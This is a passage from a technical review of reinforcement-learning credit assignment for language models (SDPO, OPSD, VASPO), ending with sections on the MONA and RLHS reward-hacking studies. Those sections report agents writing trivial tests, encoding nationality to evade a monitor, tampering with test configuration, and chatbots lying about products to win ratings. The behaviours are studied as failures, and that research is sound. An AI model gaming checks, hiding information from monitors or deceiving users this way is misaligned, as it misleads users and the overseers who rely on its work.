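2. The environment returns feedback in words. Here it is an instruction not to include n, but in programming tasks it is usually an error message or a failed test.
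3. A program builds a new prompt from the question, the feedback and an instruction to solve the original question correctly. It then adds the student's original answer, as if the model were writing it again.
4. The model computes the probabilities of the possible tokens at each position in that answer. It writes no new text, so this step takes little time.
5. The credit for a token is the change in its log-probability.

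If x is the question, f the feedback and y_<t the answer so far, the credit for a possible next token v is

Aₜ(v) = log π(v | x, f, y_<t) − log π(v | x, y_<t)

In the example, most of the code gets a credit close to zero, and the teacher's probabilities differ from the student's mainly on where the range should end. At every position, the update moves the student's probabilities for the 100 most likely tokens towards the teacher's, so a better token can gain probability even if the student didn't write it.

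The teacher has to change more slowly than the student. When Hübotter and colleagues used the student's current parameters for the teacher too, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged. Accuracy reached 48.8% with a teacher frozen at the start and 50.6% with the best slowly changing teacher.

### A hindsight ratio that depends on the prompt

The credit has the form of a log hindsight ratio, log(h/π), with the feedback as the known fact. HCAPO and RELACE also estimate h by adding the outcome to a prompt, but they score whole actions.

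But an exact h would often give the wrong sign here. In the two-action task, 80% of failures follow b, so the exact log ratio given a failure is +0.47 for b and −0.92 for a. Training on these numbers would make the agent choose b more often, and so fail more often. Similarly, an exact h given a division-by-zero error would raise the probability of the line that caused the error.

SDPO avoids this problem because its prompt asks for a correct solution. The teacher estimates what a model that knows about the error would write, not which tokens were likely to have come before the error. The closest exact quantity is h given success, with the feedback as a hint. Russo's theorem would apply if there were no hint, and imitating this distribution could not lower the success rate, but the hint makes the student also imitate choices that depend on information it won't have. Hübotter and colleagues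 acknowledge that their credits are biased with respect to expected reward.

### Feedback on this attempt or on another

The teacher's prompt can contain the result of the attempt it is scoring or a successful attempt at the same question. Only the first is an outcome of the student's own actions. Hübotter and colleagues compared them on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems, using a model with 8 billion parameters:

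| Added to the teacher's prompt | Teacher's accuracy before training (%) | Student's accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Result of this attempt | 32.5 | 39.9 |
| A successful attempt | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| Both kinds of information | 42.5 | 48.3 |
| Both kinds, plus the text of this attempt | 39.3 | 44.5 |

The student started at 27.9%, so feedback on its own attempts helped. But GRPO reached 41.2% in the main experiment, which ran longer, so there is no sign that this kind of feedback alone beats GRPO.

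The improvement in the third row may come from having feedback for more answers rather than from the teacher combining the two kinds of information. The standard prompt includes the error message only if no attempt at the question succeeded. If this experiment followed the same rule, each answer got one kind of feedback or the other, never both.

The last row shows what happens when the action leaks to the teacher. The teacher tended to repeat the student's answer when that answer was in its prompt. The environment returned the same output for the teacher's new answer as for the student's in 30% of cases, compared with 10% when the prompt left out the student's answer. The trained student's answers also varied less.

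The standard method has a similar leak. If an attempt succeeds, the prompt presents that attempt as the correct solution, so the teacher can copy the text it is scoring. If only the tokens the student wrote received credit, this would reward unlikely tokens, whether or not they helped. SDPO also gives credit to alternative tokens, so the update instead pulls the student towards the copied solution, much like ordinary imitation of successful attempts.

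The student's most common method is then also the one the teacher sees most often. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation for mathematics, describes a measurement by Nicolicioiu and colleagues that is consistent with this. Self-distillation raised a model's average success rate from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeded fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. The model therefore found fewer of the rare solutions.

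### SDPO compared with GRPO

In the main programming experiment, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy and GRPO 41.2%, averaged over three seeds. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. To test whether token-level credit explained the gain, Hübotter and colleagues averaged the credits within each answer and gave all its tokens the same value, as GRPO does. This version did worse than full SDPO but still beat GRPO. Some of the gain therefore comes from the information in the feedback, regardless of how credit is divided among tokens.

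SDPO was also tested on science questions and tool use, where the environment returns only a reward. The teacher's extra information is then always a successful attempt, so a failed answer is scored using the outcome of a different attempt, and a question that no attempt solves gives no signal. Average accuracy was 70.2% for SDPO and 66.6% for GRPO. About 70% of the total gain comes from one of the ten comparisons, chemistry with an Olmo3 model, in which SDPO scored 80.0% and GRPO 56.7%. GRPO did better in three of the ten.

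SDPO depends on how well the model can use feedback. Its advantage grew with model size, and a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse with SDPO than with GRPO. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, combining the credit from both methods worked better than SDPO alone.

Feedback on the student's own attempt is most useful when no attempt has succeeded yet, because GRPO's advantages are then all zero. Hübotter and colleagues selected programming problems that the original model solved less than 3% of the time with 64 attempts, and trained on one problem at a time. SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to reach the same probability of finding a solution.

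### Replacing the feedback with a reference solution

A related method, on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), gives the teacher a reference solution instead of feedback. The solution is privileged information, but it isn't hindsight about the student's attempt. The teacher is usually a frozen copy of the original model.

OPSD is appealing because it takes little compute. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 50 steps, once with OPSD and once with GRPO. OPSD took 0.66 GPU-hours and reached 38.0% accuracy, while GRPO took 114 GPU-hours and reached 37.1%. On an 8-billion-parameter model, however, OPSD lowered accuracy from 64.1% to 60.8%, while GRPO lowered it to 63.4%. A model that scored 34.7% after learning from worked examples fell to 2.0% after OPSD, mostly failing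 to give its answer in the required format.

Four studies varied the teacher's reference to find out what it contributes. Li, Xue and colleagues averaged results over five models. Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained Qwen3 models, which can either answer directly or "think", that is, write a long chain of reasoning first. Their student always answered directly. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, also trained a student on direct answers but tested it with thinking switched on. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, used thinking in both training and testing. The table gives the change in accuracy on mathematics from before this training, in percentage points, with a dash where the comparison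 has no such condition:

| Experiment | No reference | Answer only | Full solution | Another problem's solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Xue and colleagues, 256-token attempts | – | −3.7 | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| Li, Xue and colleagues, 1,024-token attempts | – | −5.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Shrestha and Tessier, 8B, direct teacher | – | – | +23.9 | +32.0 |
| Shrestha and Tessier, 8B, thinking teacher | +24.7 | – | +23.8 | – |
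| Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 1.7B | +1.8 | +2.4 | +3.1 | +1.6 |
| Kaur and colleagues, 1.7B, self-teacher | – | – | −6.4 | – |
| Kaur and colleagues, 1.7B, larger teacher | +2.0 | – | −2.2 | – |

In both experiments by Li, Xue and colleagues, showing the teacher the solution to an unrelated problem worked better than showing it only the correct answer. In the first experiment by Shrestha and Tessier, the unrelated solution led to a score eight points higher than the correct solution did. They trained each condition only once, but the unrelated solution also did better on three competition tests with the two smaller models.

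These results would make little sense if the student were mainly learning the content of the reference. Shrestha and Tessier suggest that it may instead be recovering reasoning behavior that the original model already had. With unrelated solutions, their 8-billion-parameter student rose from 25.0%, 19.7% and 13.1% on the three competitions to 71.9%, 61.7% and 42.2%. Kaur and colleagues report 75.8%, 70.0% and 44.8% for the same model with thinking switched on and no extra training. The test settings differ, but training apparently brought the student close to what the model could already do.

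Experiments in which the teacher sees no reference solution support this explanation. When a thinking teacher scores direct answers, its prompt setting differs from the student's even without the solution. In the study by Zhang, Chow and colleagues, this difference alone produced a gain of 1.8 points, compared with 3.1 points when the teacher saw a full solution. In a similar test by Li, Xue and colleagues, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 55.4% without the solution and to 56.2% with it. Comparing OPSD only with the original model therefore greatly overstates the value of the reference solution in these settings.

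The reference's content still matters in some cases. Zhang, Chow and colleagues replaced two kinds of correct reference with text of the same length about another problem, and accuracy fell by about two points each time. These were single training runs, but the differences remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The 1.3-point benefit of the full solution over no reference did not remain significant. Their result for unrelated solutions also conflicts with Shrestha and Tessier's, perhaps because the students and teachers used thinking differently, though no experiment has isolated the reason.

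Whether an answer is correct seems to matter even less. Li, Xue and colleagues gave teachers wrong answers produced by a fixed rule. The 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 42.2% with wrong answers and 39.9% with correct ones, and a 7-billion-parameter model reached 58.9% with wrong answers and 57.4% with correct ones. The teachers may have made little use of the answer. Averaged over ten models before training, a teacher given only the answer had the same most likely next token as the student at 98% of positions, compared with 93% for a teacher given the full solution.

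### How an answer leaks

Answer leakage occurs when the teacher favors text that only someone who knew the answer would have good reason to write. By Bayes' rule, an exact log ratio for a reference z would be

log P(z | x, y_<t, v) − log P(z | x, y_<t)

This quantity is the pointwise mutual information between the token and the reference. It is high for a token that points towards the reference, even if the student's context gave no basis for choosing that token. A token that begins a check can get a low score, because there is little reason to check when the solution is already available. Robert and Qader attribute this analysis to Shen and colleagues.

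The earlier example of ten questions that look alike but have different answers shows how this can teach a student to answer confidently without knowing the answer. Suppose the student works through the problem half the time, which always gives the right answer, and otherwise guesses among the ten answers. Its success rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55%. A teacher with the solution is always right, stating the answer immediately 90% of the time and working through the problem the other 10%.

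The student can't tell the ten questions apart, so it matches the teacher most closely by averaging the teacher's behavior across them. (This is exact for the distance that OPSD usually minimizes.) It therefore works through the problem only 10% of the time and guesses the other 90%. Its success rate falls to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%, even though the teacher never makes a mistake.

Kaur and colleagues found a similar pattern in models trained to think at length. All five models they trained with full solutions lost 0.8 to 6.4 points of accuracy. With the solution in its prompt, the original model wrote much shorter answers and usually became more accurate. The trained models also learned to write shorter answers, but without the gain in accuracy. They did as well as the original model or better when limited to 4,000–8,000 tokens, but did worse when allowed more than 32,000.

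The comparison with a larger teacher is the best evidence that showing the teacher the solution can itself harm the student. Kaur and colleagues used the same student, the same 8-billion-parameter teacher and the same maximum attempt length in both conditions. The student's accuracy rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when the teacher had only the question, and fell to 35.0% when the teacher also had the solution. Short training attempts alone can't explain this difference, because both conditions used them.

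It is harder to show that the harm comes from losing self-correction. In one attempt that ended with a wrong answer, the teacher that had seen the solution gave the words "But" and "wait" credits of −1.96 and −4.97. In another, which ended correctly, it gave one "but" a credit of −12.70. Its student used "wait" 3.85 times per 1,000 tokens before training and 2.54 times after. The student whose teacher had not seen the solution used it 3.79 times after training. Across the five self-taught models, verification words became 17% less frequent relative to length, but backtracking words only about 2% less frequent. Kaur and colleagues do not claim that these changes caused the loss of accuracy.

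Zhang, Chow and colleagues tested this explanation by removing or reducing the training penalty on correction words. The students used these words about as often as before, and their accuracy didn't improve. Teachers also lowered the probability of these words in direct answers, yet training on direct answers improved accuracy. Lower scores for correction words therefore don't by themselves predict harm. But the test used direct answers, so losing these words could still hurt a model trained on long reasoning.

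The kind of attempt the student makes has a large effect. Zhang, Chow and colleagues kept the references and the test unchanged but replaced short direct answers with long thinking attempts in training, and the gains became losses in both model families they tested. The attempts were also longer, and the teacher scored a smaller proportion of each one, so the experiment doesn't show which difference caused the losses.

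A student can write "wait" less often without becoming less accurate. SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's, and were more accurate overall. In one example, GRPO's answer contained "Wait" 25 times, repeated the same calculation and was wrong, while SDPO's much shorter answer was right. The effect on accuracy depends on whether the student stops repeating itself or stops making checks it needs.

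*Leaky Students* studies a separate problem, the memorization of reference answers. It uses membership inference, which tries to determine from a model's behavior whether a particular example was in its training data. A student can memorize an answer without becoming overconfident on new questions, and a membership test would not detect a student that had learned to skip checks without memorizing any answers.

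### Giving the teacher less, or a different task

Giving the teacher less information is one proposed remedy, but the studies disagree about what to remove. Kaur and colleagues found that the final answer alone did less harm than a full solution, whereas Li, Xue and colleagues found the opposite. The studies differ in their models, training objectives and attempt lengths. Robert and Qader rank the final answer as the riskiest reference, above full solutions, plans and error messages, because the student can't reconstruct it. They describe the ranking as only partly supported, and Kaur and colleagues' result contradicts the order of its top two items.

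Feedback that follows the student's own attempt looks more promising. Robert and Qader describe an experiment by Kara and Ersoy in which a critic model copied the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. The student scored 5.27 points higher when its teacher had this corrected version than when its teacher had the reference solution. The reference changed the teacher's probabilities throughout the answer, including at correct steps, while the corrected version changed them mainly at the mistakes. Copying the student's text would normally leak the action, but here the critic copies only the steps it judges correct, so the quality of the credit depends on the critic's judgment.

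Other methods use the teacher differently depending on the result of the attempt. SRPO, for example, trains on correct answers with GRPO and uses self-distillation only for failed ones. This fits another study's finding, reported by Robert and Qader, that a teacher's scores help mainly on wrong attempts and are mostly noise on correct ones.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VASPO*, change what the solution is used for. The student answers without it. A critic then reads the solution and the answer up to a given token, and predicts whether the student will succeed if it continues without help. The advantage is the actual result minus this prediction:

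Aₜ = G − V(x, y_<t, z)

The solution z was fixed before the attempt and the critic isn't given the next token, so V is a valid baseline even when its predictions are inaccurate. For a given question, the solution doesn't change the true value, but it can make that value easier to estimate. The critic predicts whether a student without the solution will succeed, so the prediction target doesn't favor text that only a writer who had seen the solution could justify.

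The self-teacher has a smaller role. When a token's advantage is positive and the teacher's probability differs enough from the student's, VASPO multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the two probabilities, limited to between 0.8 and 1.2. It leaves negative advantages unchanged. The teacher can strengthen or weaken a positive update but can't reverse it. Scaling only the positive advantages makes the update biased.

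On six sets of mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 49.8% before training, 50.6% after PPO, 53.2% after VASPO and 34.8% after OPSD. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo3 model averaged 31.6% after PPO, 33.4% after VASPO and 23.7% after OPSD. Using the solutions to predict success therefore improved results, while training the student to imitate a teacher that had read them made results much worse.

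Wu and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. On four of the mathematics sets, PPO averaged 53.5%. Giving the critic the solution raised this to 55.7%, and adding the teacher raised it to 56.3%, so most of the gain in mathematics came from the critic. On logic puzzles, the teacher added more than the critic did, 1.2 points compared with 0.5. When the critic and teacher received only the final answer, the mathematics average fell to 54.6%, so the worked steps were useful there.

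Seeing the solution made the critic's predictions less accurate near the beginning of an answer and more accurate near the end. Wu and colleagues also update the critic on each batch of attempts before it scores those same attempts. This weakens the guarantee against bias, because the baseline can partly reflect the results it is subtracted from. However, leaving out the update lowered the mathematics average from 56.3% to 55.0%.

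VASPO has so far been tested only on single answers, and Wu and colleagues warn that it can't use feedback from the end of an attempt to evaluate earlier steps. A critic given the final error message would produce a baseline close to the return, so subtracting it would leave almost no credit.

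## Experiments on what the agent learns to pursue

Most of the agents described so far trained on tasks where a program could reliably check the result. When the check is unreliable, an agent can earn a high reward by doing something its designers would not want, which researchers call reward hacking. Two papers from January 2025 give seemingly opposite advice for preventing it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) recommends that an overseer score each step by predicting how useful it will be, without seeing what happens next. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) recommends that evaluators judge an assistant's advice only after seeing its consequences.

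### An exploit in two steps

Suppose a coding agent takes two steps. First it either reads the specification or moves a settings file. Then it submits its code, and a test program gives a reward of 1 if it finds no failures. If the agent reads the specification, its code works and passes 60% of the time. If it moves the file, the test program finds no tests to run and so reports no failures, which means even broken code earns 1.

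| First step | Average reward | Share of programs that work | Overseer's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the specification | 0.6 | 60% | 0.6 |
| Move the settings file | 1 | 0% | 0 |

If the policy chooses each first step half the time, V is 0.8, so moving the file has an advantage of +0.2 and reading has an advantage of −0.2. The exact hindsight ratios given success are 1.25 and 0.75, which give the same advantages. These calculations are correct, but the reward is faulty, so accurate credit assignment also reinforces the step that prepared the exploit.

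An overseer shown only the first step sees no use in moving the file and forecasts 0. If training scores the first step by this forecast alone, the agent learns to read the specification. Its average reward is 0.6 instead of 1, but 60% of its programs work instead of none. The agent still earns 1 whenever it happens to move the file, but that reward no longer makes moving the file more likely.

A judge that sees the whole transcript might notice that no tests ran and penalize the first step. Scoring in hindsight can therefore either expose an exploit or reward it. Farquhar and colleagues are concerned with exploits that no judge would recognize, even after seeing the outcome.

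### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an undesired strategy earns a high return through at least two steps that are necessary together but insufficient alone. The agent learns to choose the action that maximizes

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's forecast of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the attempt. Later rewards don't enter the formula. Unlike a potential-based shaping reward, the approval is never cancelled by later steps, so it can change which policy is best.

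Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to choose actions for their effect on later states or rewards. It can still have an incentive to influence the approval, for example by making a useless action look promising. The method also can't stop exploits that take only one step, such as writing code that contains the expected output of every test.

They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes the code. Another model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much they cover, and the code earns a reward for passing them. (The prompt told the agent to program badly, because otherwise it was too good at these problems for training to improve it.)

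After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was exploiting its own tests. For a sorting problem, it wrote ten identical tests using an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent used Python's sorting function. Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned higher measured rewards but did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

In the second environment, the agent summarizes a loan application and then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. A decision earns +1 if it matches a label and −1 if it doesn't. The applicant's nationality always predicts the label, while their finances predict it 70% of the time, so an agent that ignores nationality can earn an average reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalizes summaries that mention nationality.

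The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher and incurred almost no penalties, because it described the same finances more favorably for Welsh applicants than for English ones. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary agent's reward fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not. In one experiment they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary agent still used a hidden code for it. They suspect that the code was easier to learn because the original model already tended not to mention nationality.

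The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid world in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the attempt when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the published training data:

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behavior |
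|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with an exact forecast | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Heath did not repeat these training runs, so the figures confirm the published data but do not independently replicate the results. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the agent unlearned the exploit. This is good evidence that MONA changes which behavior training rewards, and doesn't merely keep the agent from discovering the exploit.

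In the two language-model environments, both methods used the same step scores and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also affected the first. These comparisons therefore show the effect of short-sighted training, not of hiding the outcome from the scorer.

### Approval that depends on the outcome

One experiment did change the information available to the scorer. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues still trained the agent one step at a time, but they replaced the model that rated its summary. A frozen model instead made a loan decision from the summary, and the reward for that decision served as the approval for the summary. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to favor one nationality. Limiting training to one step no longer prevented the exploit, because the approval for the first step already included the consequences of the second.

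Many process reward models learn from labels based on sampled continuations, and these labels similarly depend on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues rule out such automatic labels as a source of approval. In the two-step example, every continuation after moving the file would pass, so a model trained on these labels would score that step 1. A scorer that reads only the prefix can therefore also reward an exploit if its training labels came from the faulty reward.

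Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of giving approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, the overseer judges whether an action would help them finish the task themselves. At the other extreme, the overseer sees the final reward of the actual attempt and calculates the same credit as ordinary reinforcement learning, which, according to the paper, removes all the benefit of MONA.

Farquhar and colleagues did not test hindsight scores like those in HCAPO. Such scores would probably also reinforce the preparation for an exploit, because they start from the reward that the exploit earned. This is an inference from the loan experiment and the two-step example.

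### The cost of a poor forecast

A short-sighted agent can't use later rewards to correct the overseer's mistakes. Suppose the overseer of the coding agent forecasts a 70% chance of success for writing code without reading the specification, when this succeeds only 20% of the time. The agent will learn to skip the specification, and its success rate will fall from 60% to 20%. The agent also won't learn a good strategy that the overseer undervalues. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which top players first thought was a mistake. They say MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn.

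To measure this cost, they added random noise to the forecasts in Camera Dropbox. As the noise increased, the fully short-sighted agent performed the intended behavior less consistently. Letting the agent optimize over several steps improved its performance, but a long enough horizon brought the exploit back. Even with a lot of noise, at least one horizon gave strong performance without reward hacking. Choosing that horizon would be harder in practice, because nobody would know how many steps an undiscovered exploit takes.

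Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it hacked less than with very noisy approval. So approval mainly helps the agent solve the task, and the short horizon protects against hacking.

An accurate forecast can still be unsafe. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer perfectly forecasts the best reward obtainable after each action, MONA produces a policy that maximizes the measured reward. In the two-step example, that forecast would be 1 for moving the file, and the agent would learn the exploit. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this in Camera Dropbox by calculating the forecast from a different reward, which subtracts 1 for every box after the first. They also warn against taking approval from a prediction market in the loan task, because traders might notice the hidden nationality and bet on a high reward without reporting the problem.

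Heath replaced the exact forecast with two trained classifiers, one predicting intended behavior and the other predicting hacking, and used the difference as approval. This version requires someone to already know the exploit, whereas MONA is meant for exploits nobody has detected. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it showed the intended behavior in only 11.9% of attempts. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. Heath notes that an agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to hack. It's therefore still unclear whether learned forecasts preserve the protection.

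### Evaluators who learn the consequences

*RLHS* starts from a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings or comparisons of its replies. People usually give this feedback before acting on the model's advice, so they have to predict how it will turn out. The model can improve its ratings by making people too optimistic about the outcome.

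Let z be the user's state of mind after the conversation, and let EU(s, z) be the benefit the user can expect if the world is in state s. Liang and colleagues define two values:

Foresight value = E[ EU(s, z) ], with s drawn from the user's beliefs

Hindsight value = E[ EU(s, z) ], with s drawn from a world model's beliefs

The world model is an AI model that predicts consequences. A false claim can raise the foresight value by changing the user's beliefs, but it can't directly change the world model's predictions if that model's prompt doesn't include the conversation. The conversation still affects the hindsight value through z, because it influences the user's decisions.

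For example, suppose a customer needs an 8K television and the store has none. Buying a suitable television would be worth 1, buying an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the assistant falsely claims that one of the televisions is 8K, the foresight value is 1 and the hindsight value is −1. If it tells the truth, both values are 0. Training therefore favors the lie if it uses foresight values and the truth if it uses hindsight values.

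Liang and colleagues tested this in simulated conversations about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a chatbot has a list of three products, and the customer needs a particular feature but can't see which products have it. Llama-3.1-70B plays the customer, simulates the consequences and compares pairs of conversations. In the "partial hindsight" version, the customer learns only about the chosen product. The true utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if they buy an unsuitable product. If they buy a suitable one, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

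The next table gives the results for a Llama-2-7B chatbot trained with PPO, which used a reward model, and with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which used the preferred and rejected conversations directly. Ratings run from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Rating, PPO | True utility, PPO | Rating, DPO | True utility, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 | 0.95 | −0.51 |
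| After simulated consequences | 0.41 | +0.18 | 0.35 | +0.18 |

Training on immediate feedback produced a chatbot that customers rated almost perfectly, although it usually led them to buy something unsuitable. When the chatbot's own smaller model simulated the consequences for PPO, true utility was +0.12, so a less accurate simulation still kept much of the benefit.

The same pattern appeared with real people. Liang and colleagues had 200 participants shop with one of two versions of a Llama-3-8B chatbot, using ten scenarios and pre-generated replies:

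| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained after simulated consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning about the product | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost the same immediate ratings, even though one was much more useful. Participants who bought something learned whether it met their requirement, so the final ratings didn't depend on the simulator used in training.

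The study is strong evidence that uninformed evaluators can reward deception, but weaker evidence that evaluators must see consequences to avoid doing so. The product list already showed whether the television had 8K resolution when the chatbot replied, so a judge with that list could have caught the lie immediately. Liang and colleagues did not test such a judge, and this privileged information might have worked as well as hindsight.

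Partial hindsight also leaves out the products that the customer didn't choose. In one published failure, two dishwashers had the required adjustable racks, at $770 and $950. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight told the customer that only the $950 one had them, and the customer bought it. The true utility was 770/950 = 0.81, but a customer who learns only that this dishwasher has adjustable racks has no reason to complain.

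Unlike methods that score steps from the record of an attempt, RLHS uses simulated consequences during training, and these may not match what would have happened after the actual conversation. The chatbot can learn to take advantage of the world model's mistakes, although Liang and colleagues argue that these do little harm because the chatbot can't influence them. If the world model always assumes that expensive products are suitable, for example, the chatbot can earn better feedback by recommending them.

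### A manipulated forecast or a manipulated result

The ordinary RLHF condition in the *RLHS* experiments resembles MONA with a poor overseer. The chatbot trains on one judgment per conversation, and the judge has to predict the outcome while relying on the chatbot for the facts. Farquhar and colleagues class flattery and similar ways of pleasing an evaluator as single-step reward hacking, which MONA doesn't prevent, so the chatbot's failure is consistent with their account.

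Liang and colleagues give priority to the danger of an assistant that misleads the person making the forecast, while Farquhar and colleagues worry more about an agent that uses several steps to corrupt the measure of success. In response to *RLHS*, Farquhar and colleagues argue that for future superhuman models it would be safer to keep approval based on forecasts and prevent single-step hacking by other means, such as giving evaluators better tools. Their experiments with Gemini 1.5 Flash can't establish this. They also advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because they considered those systems' exploits easy enough to detect and correct.

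Both groups tested approval based on simulated consequences. In the loan task, a frozen model simulated the decision, and in the store, a model simulated the customer. The agent could influence either model through its text. The harm this caused depended on whether the simulated result measured something people wanted. In the store, the feedback depended on whether the customer got a suitable product, so the agent's influence did little harm. In the loan task, it led to discrimination because the reward itself favored one nationality.

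The coding example can go wrong in both ways. A judge who learns only that the tests found no failures will credit moving the settings file, but a judge who sees users try to run the program will not. An overseer who forecasts without seeing any result will normally give the move no credit. But if the agent adds a note claiming that the move fixes a known bug, the overseer might forecast 0.7, and MONA would then train the agent to move the file and write such notes.

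A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that compares MONA with RLHS. A fair comparison would need a task like this one, in which the agent can both mislead the overseer and tamper with the tests. It would measure how many programs really work when approval comes from a forecast, from the reported test result, or from simulated users who run the code. It should also include a judge who has the correct program but sees no consequences, to separate the benefit of hindsight from the benefit of privileged information.
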